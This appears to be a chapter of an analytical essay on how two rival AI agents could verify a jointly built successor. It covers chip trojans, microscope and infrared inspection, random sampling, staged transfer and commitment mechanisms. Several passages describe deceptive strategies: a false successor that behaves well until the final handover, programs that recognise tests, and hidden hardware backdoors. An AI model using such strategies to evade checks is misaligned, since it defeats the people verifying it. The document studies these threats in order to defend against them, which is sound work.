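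Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, says that most kinds of inspection, including electron microscopy, would miss a change in doping. Dorschel and colleagues cite later work that made doping visible under an electron microscope, but they expect that getting uniformly good images of a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

A2, a trojan that University of Michigan researchers presented in 2016, is visible in principle but can be as small as a single logic gate on a chip that has millions or billions of them. It is an analog circuit, so it responds to gradual changes in voltage instead of only to ones and zeros. The researchers put it into a real processor, where it did nothing until an unlikely series of events occurred, and then gave the attacker control.

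Testing a chip's behaviour is a poor defence against trojans that wait like this. If a trojan responds to only one 64-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 585 years to try them all. Dorschel and colleagues recommend testing because it is cheap, but only in addition to looking at the chip.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

The best public evidence on checking chips by looking at them comes from *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, a 2023 study by Endres Puschner and colleagues. They used four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, from oldest to newest). One team created differences between the chips and their layout files, and the other team had to find them.

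Chips of this kind consist largely of **standard cells**, ready-made blocks that each perform a simple logical step, such as outputting 1 only when both inputs are 1. A factory offers a library of hundreds of types. In one part of the test, six cells on each chip were of a different type from the one in the layout. The searching team removed material from the back of the chip, photographed the cells with an electron microscope, and used software to compare each image with the cell type in the layout. A person then had to check every mismatch.

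Dorschel and colleagues later ran a method of their own on the same images:

| Generation | Cells altered | Missed in 2023 | False alarms in 2023 | Missed in 2026 | False alarms in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | Over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The 2023 method found 21 of the 24 altered cells, and all three misses were on the newest chip. It wasn't clear whether the images were too poor or the cells too similar. A better microscope would help if the problem was image quality.

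To find out, Dorschel and colleagues looked at the vias, tiny metal plugs that connect one layer of a chip to another and show up as bright dots. They combined 50 examples of each cell type into one pattern of dots, which removed most of the noise in individual images. They then scored each pair of types by the share of dots that lined up. For example, two versions of one cell had 16 dots between them, 12 of which lined up, so they scored 0.75. To search for trojans, the software checks whether some other type fits a cell's image better than the type in the layout does.

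Their method found all 24 alterations, although in the 65-nanometre images it mistook bright specks for vias thousands of times. They write that it reduced false alarms in three of the four generations, but their figures show a reduction in only two. The sample is also small, since a method that missed 12 per cent of alterations would still have about a 5 per cent chance of finding all 24.

The bigger weakness is that the 2023 team didn't choose cells that look alike, whereas B would. When Dorschel and colleagues compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions, they found five pairs in the 28-nanometre library with identical patterns of dots. The 90- and 40-nanometre libraries had one such pair each. The 65-nanometre library had none, but its closest pair scored 0.97. Most of these pairs are opposites, in which one type outputs 1 wherever the other outputs 0.

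The 28-nanometre images contain about 9,600 cells of the types in those five pairs, and B could swap any of them for its twin with little risk of detection. Sharper pictures of the same kind wouldn't help, because the dots are in the same places in both cells. Dorschel and colleagues also designed, but didn't manufacture, versions of a small open-source processor in which such swaps disable the checks that keep ordinary programs away from protected memory.

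The designers of a 28-nanometre chip can defend against this by leaving out the nine cell types in those pairs. Dorschel and colleagues found that doing so had a negligible effect on the chip's size, speed and power use. The factory still has those types in its library, but any that B puts in will look different from the cell the layout specifies at that spot. A and B could leave these types out of any chip they design themselves, such as the ones in their gates.

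### Looking through the back of a finished chip

The electron microscope destroys the chip, so the chip A has checked can never run anything. Huang calls this a gap between the time of checking and the time of use. Powerful X-rays can map a chip's transistors without destroying it, but they require a particle accelerator the size of a building. A would have to send its chip to one of the few such accelerators in the world, and Huang points out that the courier might tamper with it on the way back.

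Huang's own method uses a modified digital camera. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary camera sensor can still faintly detect this light without its infrared filter. Huang shines a 1,070-nanometre lamp on the back of a chip already soldered to its board. The light passes through the silicon, reflects off the lowest layer of metal and returns to the camera. The signal is about a hundred times weaker than with visible light, but an exposure of a few seconds makes up for that. The method requires a package that leaves the back of the silicon bare, as many modern packages do.

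In one of Huang's images, each pixel covers 1.67 micrometres, about twice the height of a logic gate in a 28-nanometre chip. He can count the memory blocks and other large parts, and estimate a block's size to within a few rows or columns of memory cells. He can't see individual gates, so he would probably miss A2 or a swapped cell, and would certainly miss a change of doping.

Huang therefore suggests combining the camera with a self-test built into the chip. A trojan could defeat the self-test by recognising it and supplying the right answers, but that takes extra circuitry. Making the answers depend on more of the chip's earlier activity increases the circuitry needed to fake them, until the trojan is large enough for the camera to detect. By his rough calculation, a few bits of information about that activity would be enough for a 28-nanometre chip, and newer chips would need more. He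 hasn't tried this on a planted trojan.

### How far this is from an AI accelerator

None of these results comes close to verifying the GPUs that would run the successor. NVIDIA's H100 has 80 billion transistors and is made with a process several generations beyond 28 nanometres. Harack, Trager and colleagues say in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report, that nobody knows how to image such a chip without destroying it. They also say there is no known way to prove that two chips are identical, so even a state that took dozens apart couldn't be sure that the next one was the same.

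Smaller features may make the comparison with the layout less reliable too. The average similarity between pairs of cells was between 0.35 and 0.37 in the three older libraries and 0.5 in the 28-nanometre one. Dorschel and colleagues predict that the trend will continue, although they have data from only one library of that generation.

A would also need a layout to compare the chip with, and NVIDIA doesn't publish its layouts. A could compare several GPUs with one another, which might expose a change to a few of them but not a change to all. An infrared camera would help a little, since large GPUs usually leave the back of the silicon bare beneath the cooler. But the memory sits beside the GPU in stacks of chips, and the camera would probably see only the top chip in each stack. Chips from some of the newest factories also have power wiring across the back, which would block the view.

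One experiment used a more recent process, the 7-nanometre generation of NVIDIA's A100 (released in 2020), but it tested prevention rather than detection. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, four teams with a total of 23 chip designers tried to produce layouts that left an attacker no room for a trojan. A team of three attackers kept trying new ways to insert one, and even the most highly optimised layouts still had weaknesses they could exploit.

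### Destroying some chips to check the rest

Suppose A and B buy 100 GPUs, and A destroys 20 at random to examine them. Assume for now that the examination never makes a mistake. If B has altered five of the 100, the first altered chip escapes the sample with probability 80/100. Given that, the second escapes with probability 79/99, and so on. The chance that A finds at least one is

1 − (80/100 × 79/99 × 78/98 × 77/97 × 76/96) = 0.68.

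If B has altered only one chip, the chance is 20/100, or 0.20.

Real examinations make mistakes. If an examination detects an altered chip only half the time, as the 2023 method did with altered cells at 28 nanometres, the chance of finding at least one altered chip falls to 0.41 when five are altered and 0.10 when one is.

Harack and colleagues conclude that inspecting samples can't protect a system in which one altered chip is enough for the attacker. That is right if the system uses nearly all the chips, as a large data centre would. A and B are in a better position, because they need only a few. Suppose they examine 20 perfectly and then pick eight of the remaining 80 at random for the successor's machine. B succeeds only if the sample contains no altered chip and the machine contains at least one:

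| Chips altered, out of 100 | Chance that A finds one | Chance that B succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 8% |
| 2 | 36% | 12% |
| 4 | 60% | 14% |
| 10 | 90% | 6% |

B does best by altering four chips, and even then it succeeds only one time in seven.

If B alters a single chip, that chip has an 8 per cent chance of ending up in the machine, however many chips A destroys. A larger pool would lower that chance. If the parties picked their eight GPUs from 800, it would be 1 per cent, and they could sell most of the rest.

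B must not be able to influence the selection. A and B can each choose a random number, exchange hashes of the numbers, then reveal the numbers and use their sum to pick the chips. The hashes prevent either party from changing its number after seeing the other's. Both then have to keep the chosen chips in sight.

All this assumes that B tampers with only some of the chips. If B altered the layout, every chip would contain the trojan, and random selection would not help. A could then find the trojan by destroying a single chip, but only if the microscope could reveal it. A change of doping in every chip would probably get past both the sample and the selection.

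### Equipment that nuclear rivals both trust

The closest human precedent is in arms control. Suppose one country has agreed to dismantle a warhead, and an inspector from another wants to confirm that the object in the container really is one. A radiation detector could confirm this, but the full reading would also reveal secrets about the warhead's design. Engineers therefore put a small computer, called an **information barrier**, between the detector and the inspector. It analyses the reading and shows only a green or a red light. Neither country would accept a device that the other had built alone, because the host worries that it might leak the reading and the inspector worries that it might show green for anything.

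One answer is to design the equipment together. Harack and colleagues note that American and Soviet technical teams did this for nuclear verification during the Cold War. The 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles relied on equipment that let the United States confirm that missiles leaving one Soviet plant complied. Work on that equipment began years before the two countries signed. The United Kingdom and Norway later jointly developed an information barrier.

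Specialists also propose choosing the equipment at random. The two sides make several copies of the device, and the inspector picks one at random for the measurement and takes the others home to dismantle. The host keeps the one that measured the warhead, since it might have stored something secret. If the host has doctored one copy out of ten, there is a nine in ten chance that the inspector will dismantle that copy rather than use it for the measurement.

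The third idea is to use very old processors. In 2019, the physicists Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser described a prototype warhead inspection device built around the 6502, a 1975 processor used in the Apple II home computer. Nobody in 1975 had any reason to plant a trojan aimed at an inspection decades later. The 6502 also has only a few thousand transistors, so both sides can examine all of them under a microscope.

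A and B could take the same approach with their gates, but not with a 6502, because it can address only 64 kilobytes of memory and Sable's proof for a 32-billion-weight model takes up 135 MiB. A processor from the 1990s would be more practical. Harack and colleagues cite published pictures of individual logic gates in Intel's 1993 Pentium as evidence that people can reliably image older chips. If a Pentium were a thousand times slower than a modern processor core, and its board could hold enough memory, it would check the Sable proof in a little over five hours, which is still tolerable for selling a factory.

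Each party could buy its own second-hand processors from sellers it picks without telling the other. The main risk is a modern counterfeit in an old package, but old chips have large features, which makes them much easier to examine than a GPU. *Verifiable ASICs* uses the same idea, with a slow chip from a trusted factory checking a fast one.

None of this makes the successor's own machine trustworthy. Arms inspectors can use old processors because telling a warhead from a decoy takes little computation, but running a large language model takes an enormous amount.

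### Moving the trust away from the AI chips

Harack and colleagues see two options. Rival states could build advanced chips together while watching each other, but that would expose the trade secrets of companies such as NVIDIA and the chip manufacturer TSMC, and they expect those companies and their governments to resist. Alternatively, the states could leave the advanced chips unverified and trust simpler hardware around them instead.

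They develop the second option in most detail. The AI chips sit in sealed enclosures, each of which might hold one chip or several hundred. Simple devices that both sides have inspected sit on the cables between the enclosures, store a copy of everything that passes, and give the other side a hash of it. In a dispute, the owner must produce data that matches the hash. A separate data centre that both sides have verified can then check the data and report whether the owner followed the rules, without revealing the data.

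This would help A and B with the problem that proofs and reruns don't show what else the machine might be doing. If every cable out of the successor's enclosure leads through devices that A trusts, B's hidden program can't send A's passwords over those cables without leaving a record. It would need another route, such as a concealed radio. Harack and colleagues warn that smaller electronics make such devices easier to hide, so inspectors have to show that nothing else in the building can transmit.

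They propose that both sides verify the building and its hardware together. Inspectors examine everything at the start. Cameras, microphones, radar and motion sensors then monitor for tampering, and inspectors return for repairs and surprise visits. The hardware must also answer cryptographic challenges every few seconds, which leaves little time to modify it unnoticed. Each sensor has its own root of trust, so B would have to defeat several at once. This seems quite feasible for one machine, but it is much harder for the millions of AI chips a treaty would have to cover.

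Monitoring also creates problems. AI chips often break down, so a chip that stops responding may be faulty rather than under attack. Sensors can also leak secrets. Harack and colleagues cite evidence that someone can extract data from a GPU, even one running in a TEE, by measuring its power use a thousand times a second. They suggest releasing only average readings over longer periods.

They also suggest designing the verification hardware in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. A would then have many more examiners than it could employ, but B would have little reason to report a flaw it could use to take everything A owns. Harack and colleagues accept that few institutions, if any, could hold out against sustained attacks from the most capable states, but they think a few years of serious effort could make rules about data-centre computation verifiable, even under pessimistic assumptions.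 That estimate concerns states, which can notice a violation and leave the agreement, whereas A has no such remedy after the handover.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, the tamper-proof enclosures described earlier, are a more compact version of the same idea. A secure processor inside the enclosure enforces rules that the parties can update without replacing the hardware, which is why the guarantees are called "flexible". The parties don't have to trust the AI chip, so they can use the fastest one available or an old one with no security features.

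For A and B, the secure processor could control what enters and leaves the GPU, and it could be simple enough to inspect. But it can't detect whether an altered GPU's results are correct unless somebody also reruns or proves the computation. In some versions, the chip would stop running, or even destroy itself, if given an instruction that broke the rules. B could trigger this mechanism to disable the successor. Harack and colleagues call the approach speculative. Its enclosure would have to withstand an opponent with plenty of time and money, which they say is very difficult.

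### Hardware that runs only proven programs

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) propose a more ambitious safeguard, powerful hardware that physically cannot run a program without a mathematical proof that the program meets an agreed specification. They call this provably compliant hardware. A "provable contract" controls it, meaning that a secure device checks for compliance before the hardware acts. They would apply this to GPUs, drones, DNA synthesis machines and chip factories.

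They mainly argue that even the most intelligent agent can't prove something false. Finding a proof may be extremely hard, but checking one is easy, and they mention a proof checker only 300 lines long. A could therefore accept a proof from an opponent much smarter than itself. The gates in the previous section are close to provable contracts.

Tegmark and Omohundro go too far, however, when they describe a violation as "provably physically impossible". A proof applies to a mathematical description of the chip, and somebody still has to establish that the chip matches the description. If B swaps one standard cell for its opposite, the proof is still valid for the description but no longer applies to the chip. The description would also have to include everything B could do to the chip from outside. Designers of TEEs left physical attacks out of their descriptions, and TEE.fail exploited that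 omission.

Extending the description to cover the enclosure, its sensors and the physics of tampering would rule out the attacks that somebody had thought of. It would also make the specification longer, and any mistake in it would become part of what the proof guarantees. The proof checker could be wrong too. Its three hundred lines are easy to read, but they run on other software and on a chip, and the Lean bugs show that even people who plan for errors in a checker can miss them.

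The proposal also fits the successor badly. Tegmark and Omohundro expect most programs on such hardware not to be neural networks, which they consider too messy inside to verify. They hope that AI will extract what a network has learned and rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof. Nobody has done this for a large language model, so A and B would have to redesign the successor before they could use such hardware. Somebody would also have to make the first compliant chips in a factory that had none of its own, and check them with microscopes, cameras and random samples.

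## How deep the chain must go between rivals

A and B could go on checking forever. After examining the chips under a microscope, they could examine the microscope, and then the computer that processes its images. To decide when to stop, each party has to compare the remaining risk with what it would gain from the merger.

### The chance that makes a handover worthwhile

Suppose A values its present position at 40. If the agreed successor receives everything, A expects an outcome worth 50, because nobody wastes resources on rivalry any more. If B's own program receives everything, A gets 0. Let p be the chance that the whole chain holds, so that the agreed successor is what runs. Handing over is then worth 50p to A on average, which is at least 40 when p is at least 0.8. In general, A should hand over when

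p ≥ (alone − betrayed) / (shared − betrayed).

The chain has five links: the files, the build tools, the loading, the identity of the machine, and the hardware. If each link holds with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the probability that all five hold is 0.95⁵ = 0.77, and A should refuse. Raising the probability for each link by one percentage point, to 0.96, brings the result to 0.82, and A should accept.

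The threshold depends heavily on A's situation:

| Alone | Betrayed | Shared | Chance A needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 50 | 0.80 |
| 40 | 0 | 42 | 0.95 |
| 40 | −100 | 50 | 0.93 |
| 40 | 20 | 50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 0 | 50 | 0.20 |

An agent that is doing well alone needs a nearly perfect chain, but it can reasonably accept a poor one if its situation becomes desperate. B can exploit this by starting an arms race. If the race cuts the value of A's position from 40 to 10, A should accept evidence it would previously have rejected. B may have a different threshold, and the chain has to meet both thresholds.

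### When the links fail together

The five links may not fail independently. For instance, if B has bribed the chipmaker, B may get both a hidden change to the chip and a key for forging reports.

A can use a bound that doesn't need independence. The chance that at least one link fails is never more than the sum of their separate chances of failing. If those chances are f₁ to f₅, then

p ≥ 1 − (f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + f₄ + f₅).

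If each of the five links holds with probability 0.95, the whole chain holds with probability at least 0.75. If each holds with probability 0.96, the chain holds with probability at least 0.80, which is just enough. Overlap between failures can even help A. If the links only ever failed together, a chain of 0.95 links would also hold with probability 0.95.

The greater danger is that A misjudges each link's chance of failing. Suppose B moves most of its effort to the chips, raising their chance of failure from 0.05 to 0.25, while the chance for each of the other four links falls to 0.01. The sum is now 0.29, so A can count on only a 0.71 chance that the whole chain holds. A should therefore estimate each link's chance of failing as if B had put its whole effort there. The total will be too pessimistic, because B can't put its whole effort into all five links at once, but overestimating the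 risk is safer than underestimating it.

A can calculate a few of these chances. When A and B bought 100 GPUs, destroyed 20 and used eight of the rest, B's best plan succeeded about one time in seven, which alone would use up 0.14 of the 0.20 risk that A can accept. If they bought 800 and destroyed 160, B's best chance would fall to about 2 per cent, assuming the examination never missed anything. A has to guess at other risks, such as the chance that the chipmaker is disloyal.

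B must also decide whether to cheat. Suppose seizing everything would be worth 80 to B, the honest merger is worth 50, and B would keep 40 if A caught it cheating and walked away. If cheating succeeds with probability s, its expected value is 80s + 40(1 − s), which is more than 50 only when s is above 0.25. If A insists on a chain that fails at most 20 per cent of the time, cheating is worth at most 48, so B should be honest.

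This works only if B loses something when an attempt fails. If A and B just repaired the fault and carried on, an attempt would be worth 80s + 50(1 − s) to B, which is more than 50 whenever s is above zero, so B should cheat every time. A therefore has to treat tampering as a reason to leave, or at least to demand a larger share. But some faults are innocent, like the one that kept Wheeler's copies of GCC from matching. A could agree to continue when both parties find and understand an innocent cause, and treat every unexplained fault as a reason against the merger.

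### Where the regress can stop

Every check relies on something that has not passed the same check, so no layer gives certainty. But A doesn't need certainty, and further checks eventually stop being worth doing. In the original example, each percentage point of p is worth half a unit to A, so a check that uses up one unit is worth doing only if it raises p by at least two points. If p has reached the threshold and no remaining check is worth doing, A can stop.

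A and B still have to choose what to leave unchecked. They could both rely on one **shared root of trust**, such as a chipmaker that neither can influence. Each could instead rely on **its own root**, for example by picking a separate compiler for double-compiling or building a separate gate. Or they could run the successor on **diverse machines** and let it act only when the machines agree.

| What they rely on | What A has to assume | What happens if B corrupts one root | What can stall the successor |
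|---|---|---|---|
| One shared root | B can't influence it | B takes everything | The root breaks down |
| A root for each party | B can't influence A's root | B takes everything, if the root is A's | Either party refuses its approval |
| Two machines that must agree | B can't corrupt both | The successor stalls | Either machine breaks down |
| Three machines, two of which must agree | B can't corrupt two | The other two outvote it | Two machines break down |

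A does best with its own root of trust, because its safety then doesn't depend on anything B chose. This works only for checks that the parties can carry out separately, such as compiling a program or checking a proof. It doesn't work for the machine that holds the successor's secrets, because there is only one and they can't each own it.

Some numbers show how agreement between machines trades betrayal for delay. Suppose B has a 10 per cent chance of corrupting each root, independently, and ignore ordinary breakdowns:

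| Arrangement | Agreed successor acts | Successor stalls | B's program acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One shared root | 90% | 0% | 10% |
| Two machines, both must agree | 81% | 18% | 1% |
| Three machines, two must agree | 97.2% | 0% | 2.8% |
| Three machines, all must agree | 72.9% | 27% | 0.1% |

If the stall comes before the transfer, A still has its 40, and two machines are worth 47.7 to A on average, compared with 45 for the shared root. If the stall comes after the transfer and freezes everything, A has nothing, and two machines are worth only 40.5 on average. So A and B should test the machines hard before the transfer to provoke disagreements, and agree on a way to return the resources if the machines disagree later.

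Two out of three looks best, at 48.6, but this again assumes independence. Three chipmakers might use the same factory or the same design software. If a flaw in something they share has a 5 per cent chance of corrupting all three, adding more machines won't bring the risk of betrayal below 5 per cent.

### The kernel and the context

Even with a perfect chain, A must still trust much besides the machine. One account of verified commitments divides this remaining trust into two parts. The **kernel** is the mechanism that people can inspect, a broader meaning than the term has in operating systems or proof checkers. The **context** is everything else that must be true for the mechanism's result to mean what people think it means.

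Two cryptocurrency disasters show the difference. In 2016, an attacker exploited a bug in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a program, and drained about $50 million. This was a failure of the kernel, and a proof that the program was correct might have prevented it. In 2022, UST, a digital currency meant to stay worth one dollar, collapsed along with the currency that supported it. About $45 billion disappeared in under a week, although the programs had no bug. People had stopped believing in the economic arrangement behind the programs, so a proof about the code would not have helped.

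For A and B, the kernel includes the files, compilers, chips and gates. The context includes the bank's willingness to honour the gates' signatures, governments' willingness to leave the data centre alone, and B's honesty about what it owns. If B has a second data centre that A has never heard of, B can hand over everything on the list and still be able to attack the successor.

The five links cover almost none of this. If the context has a 10 per cent chance of failing, that uses up half of A's allowance for failure, and A can be at most 90 per cent confident even with a perfect kernel. At some point A would learn more by searching for B's hidden assets than by buying a better microscope.

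### When only two groups remain

In his 2008 message, Dai noticed another limit for minds that can't merge but can rewrite themselves to pursue a common goal. They could form larger and larger groups, with a trusted third party verifying each agreement. But Dai asked who would verify the agreement once only two groups were left, and he thought the process might stop there.

Joint construction avoids this problem in principle, because the parties check the successor themselves, but in practice much of the chain still depends on outsiders. A chipmaker certifies the keys, a bank honours the signatures, and other people may hold some of the gates. If A and B own everything between them, each of these outsiders belongs to one or the other. A and B can then share a root only if both can examine it completely, as with the old processors that specialists proposed for arms-control equipment. Otherwise,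 they would have to use roots of their own, machines they had both watched, and tests that need no manufacturer's secret.

Rivals could look for other ways to make their promises believable. Leskelä's *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* surveys the options for advanced AIs when no single AI dominates. It defines commitment ability as an agent's ability to give others the same picture of its future behaviour that it has itself.

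| Mechanism | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Transparent designs | Agents read one another's code and goals | Trained systems may be as hard to read as brains |
| Jointly built arbitrator | A far more capable system judges whether promises are sincere | It is expensive and may still fail to understand the agents |
| Trust networks | Two strangers rely on an intermediary whom both trust | Trust depends on shared history or similar design |
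| Automatic devices | A simple machine carries out the promise | It can't express complicated deals and may misfire |
| Delegation | An agent with different incentives bargains for its principal | The other side still has to verify the delegate |
| Repeated dealings | A cheat loses future business | Agents may behave well only while little is at stake |

Leskelä argues that if several agents of similar ability build the arbitrator together, each can be fairly confident that no single agent has secretly biased it. But the arbitrator would be jointly built, as the successor would be, so A and B would need the same chain of evidence before they could believe its verdicts and use it in place of the missing third party.

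Leskelä also doubts that greater intelligence would be enough to read a complicated mind. Researchers have mapped the wiring of a worm with only 302 neurons but still mostly don't understand it. A commenter on the forum version, *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios*, replied that the worm may be a poor comparison, because researchers have its wiring but apparently not the strengths of its connections. An arbitrator would have all of an AI's weights. The objection seems fair, although a network that is easy to run from its weights can still be hard to understand.

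Leskelä concludes that every mechanism has potentially serious drawbacks but that agents could combine several. A and B's plan already combines a design both can read, joint construction and automatic gates. Leskelä adds that the question is often whether cooperation gains enough to justify the effort. The merger gains A only 10. If A expects to spend 2 on verification, it should begin only if it can reach p = 42/50, or 0.84. If it expects to spend 10, it shouldn't begin.

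### From the agreed files to switch-on

The parties should complete every reversible step before the irreversible one, and whoever could exploit a choice should have to commit before hearing it. They should also set their limits at the start, because a party that has spent years on a merger will be tempted to lower its standards at the end. A full procedure could look like this:

| Step | What A and B do | A stops if |
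|---|---|---|
| 1. Set limits | Each works out the p it needs and how much risk it will accept at each link | No affordable chain can reach that p |
| 2. Fix the files | Each audits the design and computes the Merkle root from its own copy | The roots differ, or something that affects behaviour lies outside the tree |
| 3. Build the programs | Each compiles the source through an independent compiler that it chose itself | The hashes differ and nobody finds an innocent reason |
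| 4. Choose the chips | They buy a large pool, pick some at random, and destroy and examine others | An examination finds an alteration, or a chosen chip leaves A's sight |
| 5. Build the gates | Each makes its own gate and tries to fool it with false proofs | A's gate signs a false order |
| 6. Assemble the machine | They work on neutral ground, reset the processors and record the keys | The guard is interrupted, or an unplanned part turns up |
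| 7. Load and attest | Each sends its own nonce and checks the reports | A report fails a check, or the list of GPUs is wrong |
| 8. Test the answers | Each asks unpredictable questions and checks the answers by proof or exact rerun | An answer fails |
| 9. Rehearse | They transfer something worthless, then recover it | Anything goes to the wrong place |
| 10. Transfer | They place their resources under the gates' joint control | B's share hasn't arrived by the deadline |
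| 11. Switch on | They repeat step 7, then let the gates accept the successor's orders | The new report differs from the old one |

If A stops during the first nine steps, it loses only the work it has done. Step 10 needs an agreed way to return the resources, because stopping there could otherwise leave everything frozen. After step 11, A can stop the successor only by making its gate reject orders, and by then B can do the same.

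A stop doesn't always end the process, but the parties may need to restart from a step before the one that failed. If the report in step 7 is wrong and nobody can say why, loading the files again won't help much, because somebody may have altered the machine. The parties should then return to step 4 and use new chips.

They should also limit the number of attempts. If B has a 5 per cent chance of getting a false machine through the procedure, and A allows three independent attempts, B's chance rises to 14 per cent. A must count all the attempts against its allowance, including those that ended in an apparently innocent fault.

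### Transferring only if the other does

In step 10, one party may worry that it will transfer its resources and the other won't. Dai suggested building the answer into the successor. If B fails to transfer, the successor acts exactly as A would, and if A fails to transfer, it acts exactly as B would. It pursues the agreed compromise only when both have transferred. In the example, with A's value first, the choices look like this:

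| | B transfers | B withholds |
|---|---|---|
| A transfers | 50, 50 | 40, 40 |
| A withholds | 40, 40 | 40, 40 |

Neither party can lose by transferring, and both gain if both do. This removes the Prisoner's Dilemma from the last step if the successor is genuine. If B's program is running instead, it won't follow the rule, and A gets 0. The conditional design therefore doesn't lower the p that A needs. It protects A from a partner who withholds resources, but A still needs the whole chain to guard against a false successor.

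The successor has to know whether B transferred everything, but it can't count assets that B has hidden. Accepting a partial transfer as complete could let B keep a private army, while treating any shortfall as a betrayal could end the merger over a lost password.

To act exactly as A would, the successor also needs A's goals and plans, perhaps including A's plans for fighting B. If these are in the agreed files, B will read them during the audit. A could encrypt them and release the key only if B defaulted, but then B would be approving a design it couldn't fully read. And if B did default, A's resources would be controlled by a machine with B's guards standing next to it. The value of 40 in the table is therefore probably optimistic.

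A and B could put the condition outside the successor instead. Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues point out in *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) that trusted hardware and smart contracts can support binding agreements without a central authority. A smart contract is a program that many computers run together on a shared ledger. It could hold both deposits and release them to the successor once both had arrived. If only one had arrived by the deadline, it could return that deposit.

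This would work for digital money, but a ledger can't hold physical assets such as a factory. The arrangement also relies on the people who run those computers. After the theft from The DAO, the Ethereum community changed the ledger to restore investors' money, which showed that enough people acting together can overrule the program. If the two deposits were worth more than the whole network, B might profit from buying control of the network.

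### Transferring in stages

A more familiar precaution is to hand over resources gradually. A could transfer a tenth, watch what the successor does, and continue only if it behaves well. If a false successor stole the first instalment, A would lose 4 instead of 40.

A patient cheat won't steal the first instalment. Leskelä makes the general point that when stakes rise over time, most agents would prefer to be honest while they are low, whatever they intend to do later. Good behaviour in the early stages is then weak evidence. Suppose A is 80 per cent sure that the successor is genuine, and thinks that nine out of ten false successors would wait for the final instalment. After nine good stages, A's confidence should rise only to

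0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.82.

The real decision may also come before the final instalment. Once the machine controls enough to take the rest by force, A no longer has a choice about the remaining stages. If that happens at 60 per cent, the sixth instalment effectively hands over everything, so A should finish all its checks before making it.

Stages are more useful if A inspects the machine between them. If each inspection has an independent 5 per cent chance of exposing a false successor, ten inspections together have about a 40 per cent chance. But each inspection has to examine something new, because a trojan that passes a test once will probably pass the same test again.

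A commenter on the forum version of Leskelä's survey was more hopeful. If honesty in small matters is poor evidence, fewer dishonest agents will bother with it, which makes it better evidence until the two effects balance. The commenter added that agents could use their early dealings to steer towards a future where many small interactions decide the important outcomes. That is reasonable advice for agents who will go on trading, but it doesn't fit a complete merger, which must eventually become irreversible.

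A and B could stop before that point and merge only part of what they own. Suppose A transfers half its resources, so that betrayal would leave it with 20, and gets half the gain, for a total of 45. The threshold is (40 − 20)/(45 − 20), which is still 0.8. A partial merger therefore needs weaker evidence only if merging the first half of the resources brings more than half the gain, as it might if the main benefit came from ending an arms race. If A's total were 47 instead of 45, the threshold would fall to 0.74.

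### Whether enforcement is easy

Some contributors to LessWrong would consider all this effort a detail. They divide any conflict into bargaining, which decides how to share the gains, and enforcement, which stops anyone from cheating. They think bargaining is very hard but enforcement is easy enough for advanced AIs. They argue that two superintelligences, being good at solving problems, would have an enormous incentive to find a method of enforcement, because war wastes resources they could have divided.

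Others reply that one agent can always fake the code it shows another, and that more capable agents are better at faking. One of these critics concluded that any two sufficiently advanced agents will go to war, though he later said he had put it too strongly.

Whether intelligence favours the checker or the forger seems to depend on the link, though both sides treat verification as a single contest. Greater intelligence is unlikely to help B find two files with the same SHA-256 hash, and it can't raise B's chance of passing a sumcheck test with a false claim above a proven limit. But it could help B a great deal in designing a trojan that no microscope reveals, or in persuading a guard to leave the room. Mathematics can protect the files and the computation, but intelligence could favour either the checker or the forger in the physical links.

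The incentive argument also accounts for only one of B's two incentives. B wants verification to work because it wants the merger, but it also wants to defeat verification because it would rather have everything. The political scientist James Fearon used a similar point to explain why rational states sometimes fight when a settlement would suit both. Either they gain by misrepresenting private information, or they can't commit to keeping the settlement. Superintelligence doesn't obviously remove either problem. Even so, the claim that code can always be faked is too pessimistic about joint construction, where A doesn't have to trust any code B presents as its own.

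### Cooperation with incomplete knowledge

Duclaux and colleagues' experiments with partial transparency offer some evidence about how much two sides need to know. The experiments used eight very simple programs, including one that always cooperates, one that always defects, and DUPOC. The programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma that paid each player 2 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. A player who defected against a cooperator got 3, and the cooperator lost 1.

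Instead of reading its opponent's code, each program received a set of probabilities about which of the eight it was facing. Duclaux and colleagues varied two quantities:

- **Transparency** is the share of the uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes, from 0 to 1.
- **Caution** is the probability a program must give to opponents it would cooperate with before it cooperates.

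In the main results, full cooperation appeared suddenly as transparency increased. With caution at 0.8, information based on how the programs behave, and transparency at 0.47, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 0.48, an equilibrium with full cooperation appeared, and every simulated population reached it. With caution at 0.5, a transparency of 0.14 was enough, or 0.07 when the information came from similarities in the source code. With caution at 1, cooperation required full transparency.

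Transparency measures how well the information separates eight known programs, whereas p is the chance that a particular machine is running a particular successor. So although A's calculation also has a threshold of 0.8, A shouldn't conclude that it can hand over once it knows about half of what there is to know. The losses are also much milder in the experiments. If mutual defection counts as being alone, A's threshold formula gives (0 + 1)/(2 + 1), or one third.

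The sharp threshold also depends on an unproven assumption about how long certain proofs have to be. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but without a single threshold.

One of their theorems applies more directly to A and B. If each player can always replace its program with one that looks the same to its opponent but takes any action the player wants, the pure equilibria have the same outcomes as in the ordinary game. For the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection. Duclaux and colleagues give the example of a program that can recognise tests. So in step 8, A's questions have to look exactly like the decisions the successor will face after the handover.

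The model has no equivalent of a bribed chipmaker, because a player can choose which program to submit but can't change the fixed rule that determines what its opponent learns about that program. Also, no program in the model can lose everything in a single move. Duclaux and colleagues say much remains to be done before the theory applies to realistic settings, especially in bridging the gap between their toy programs and large neural networks.
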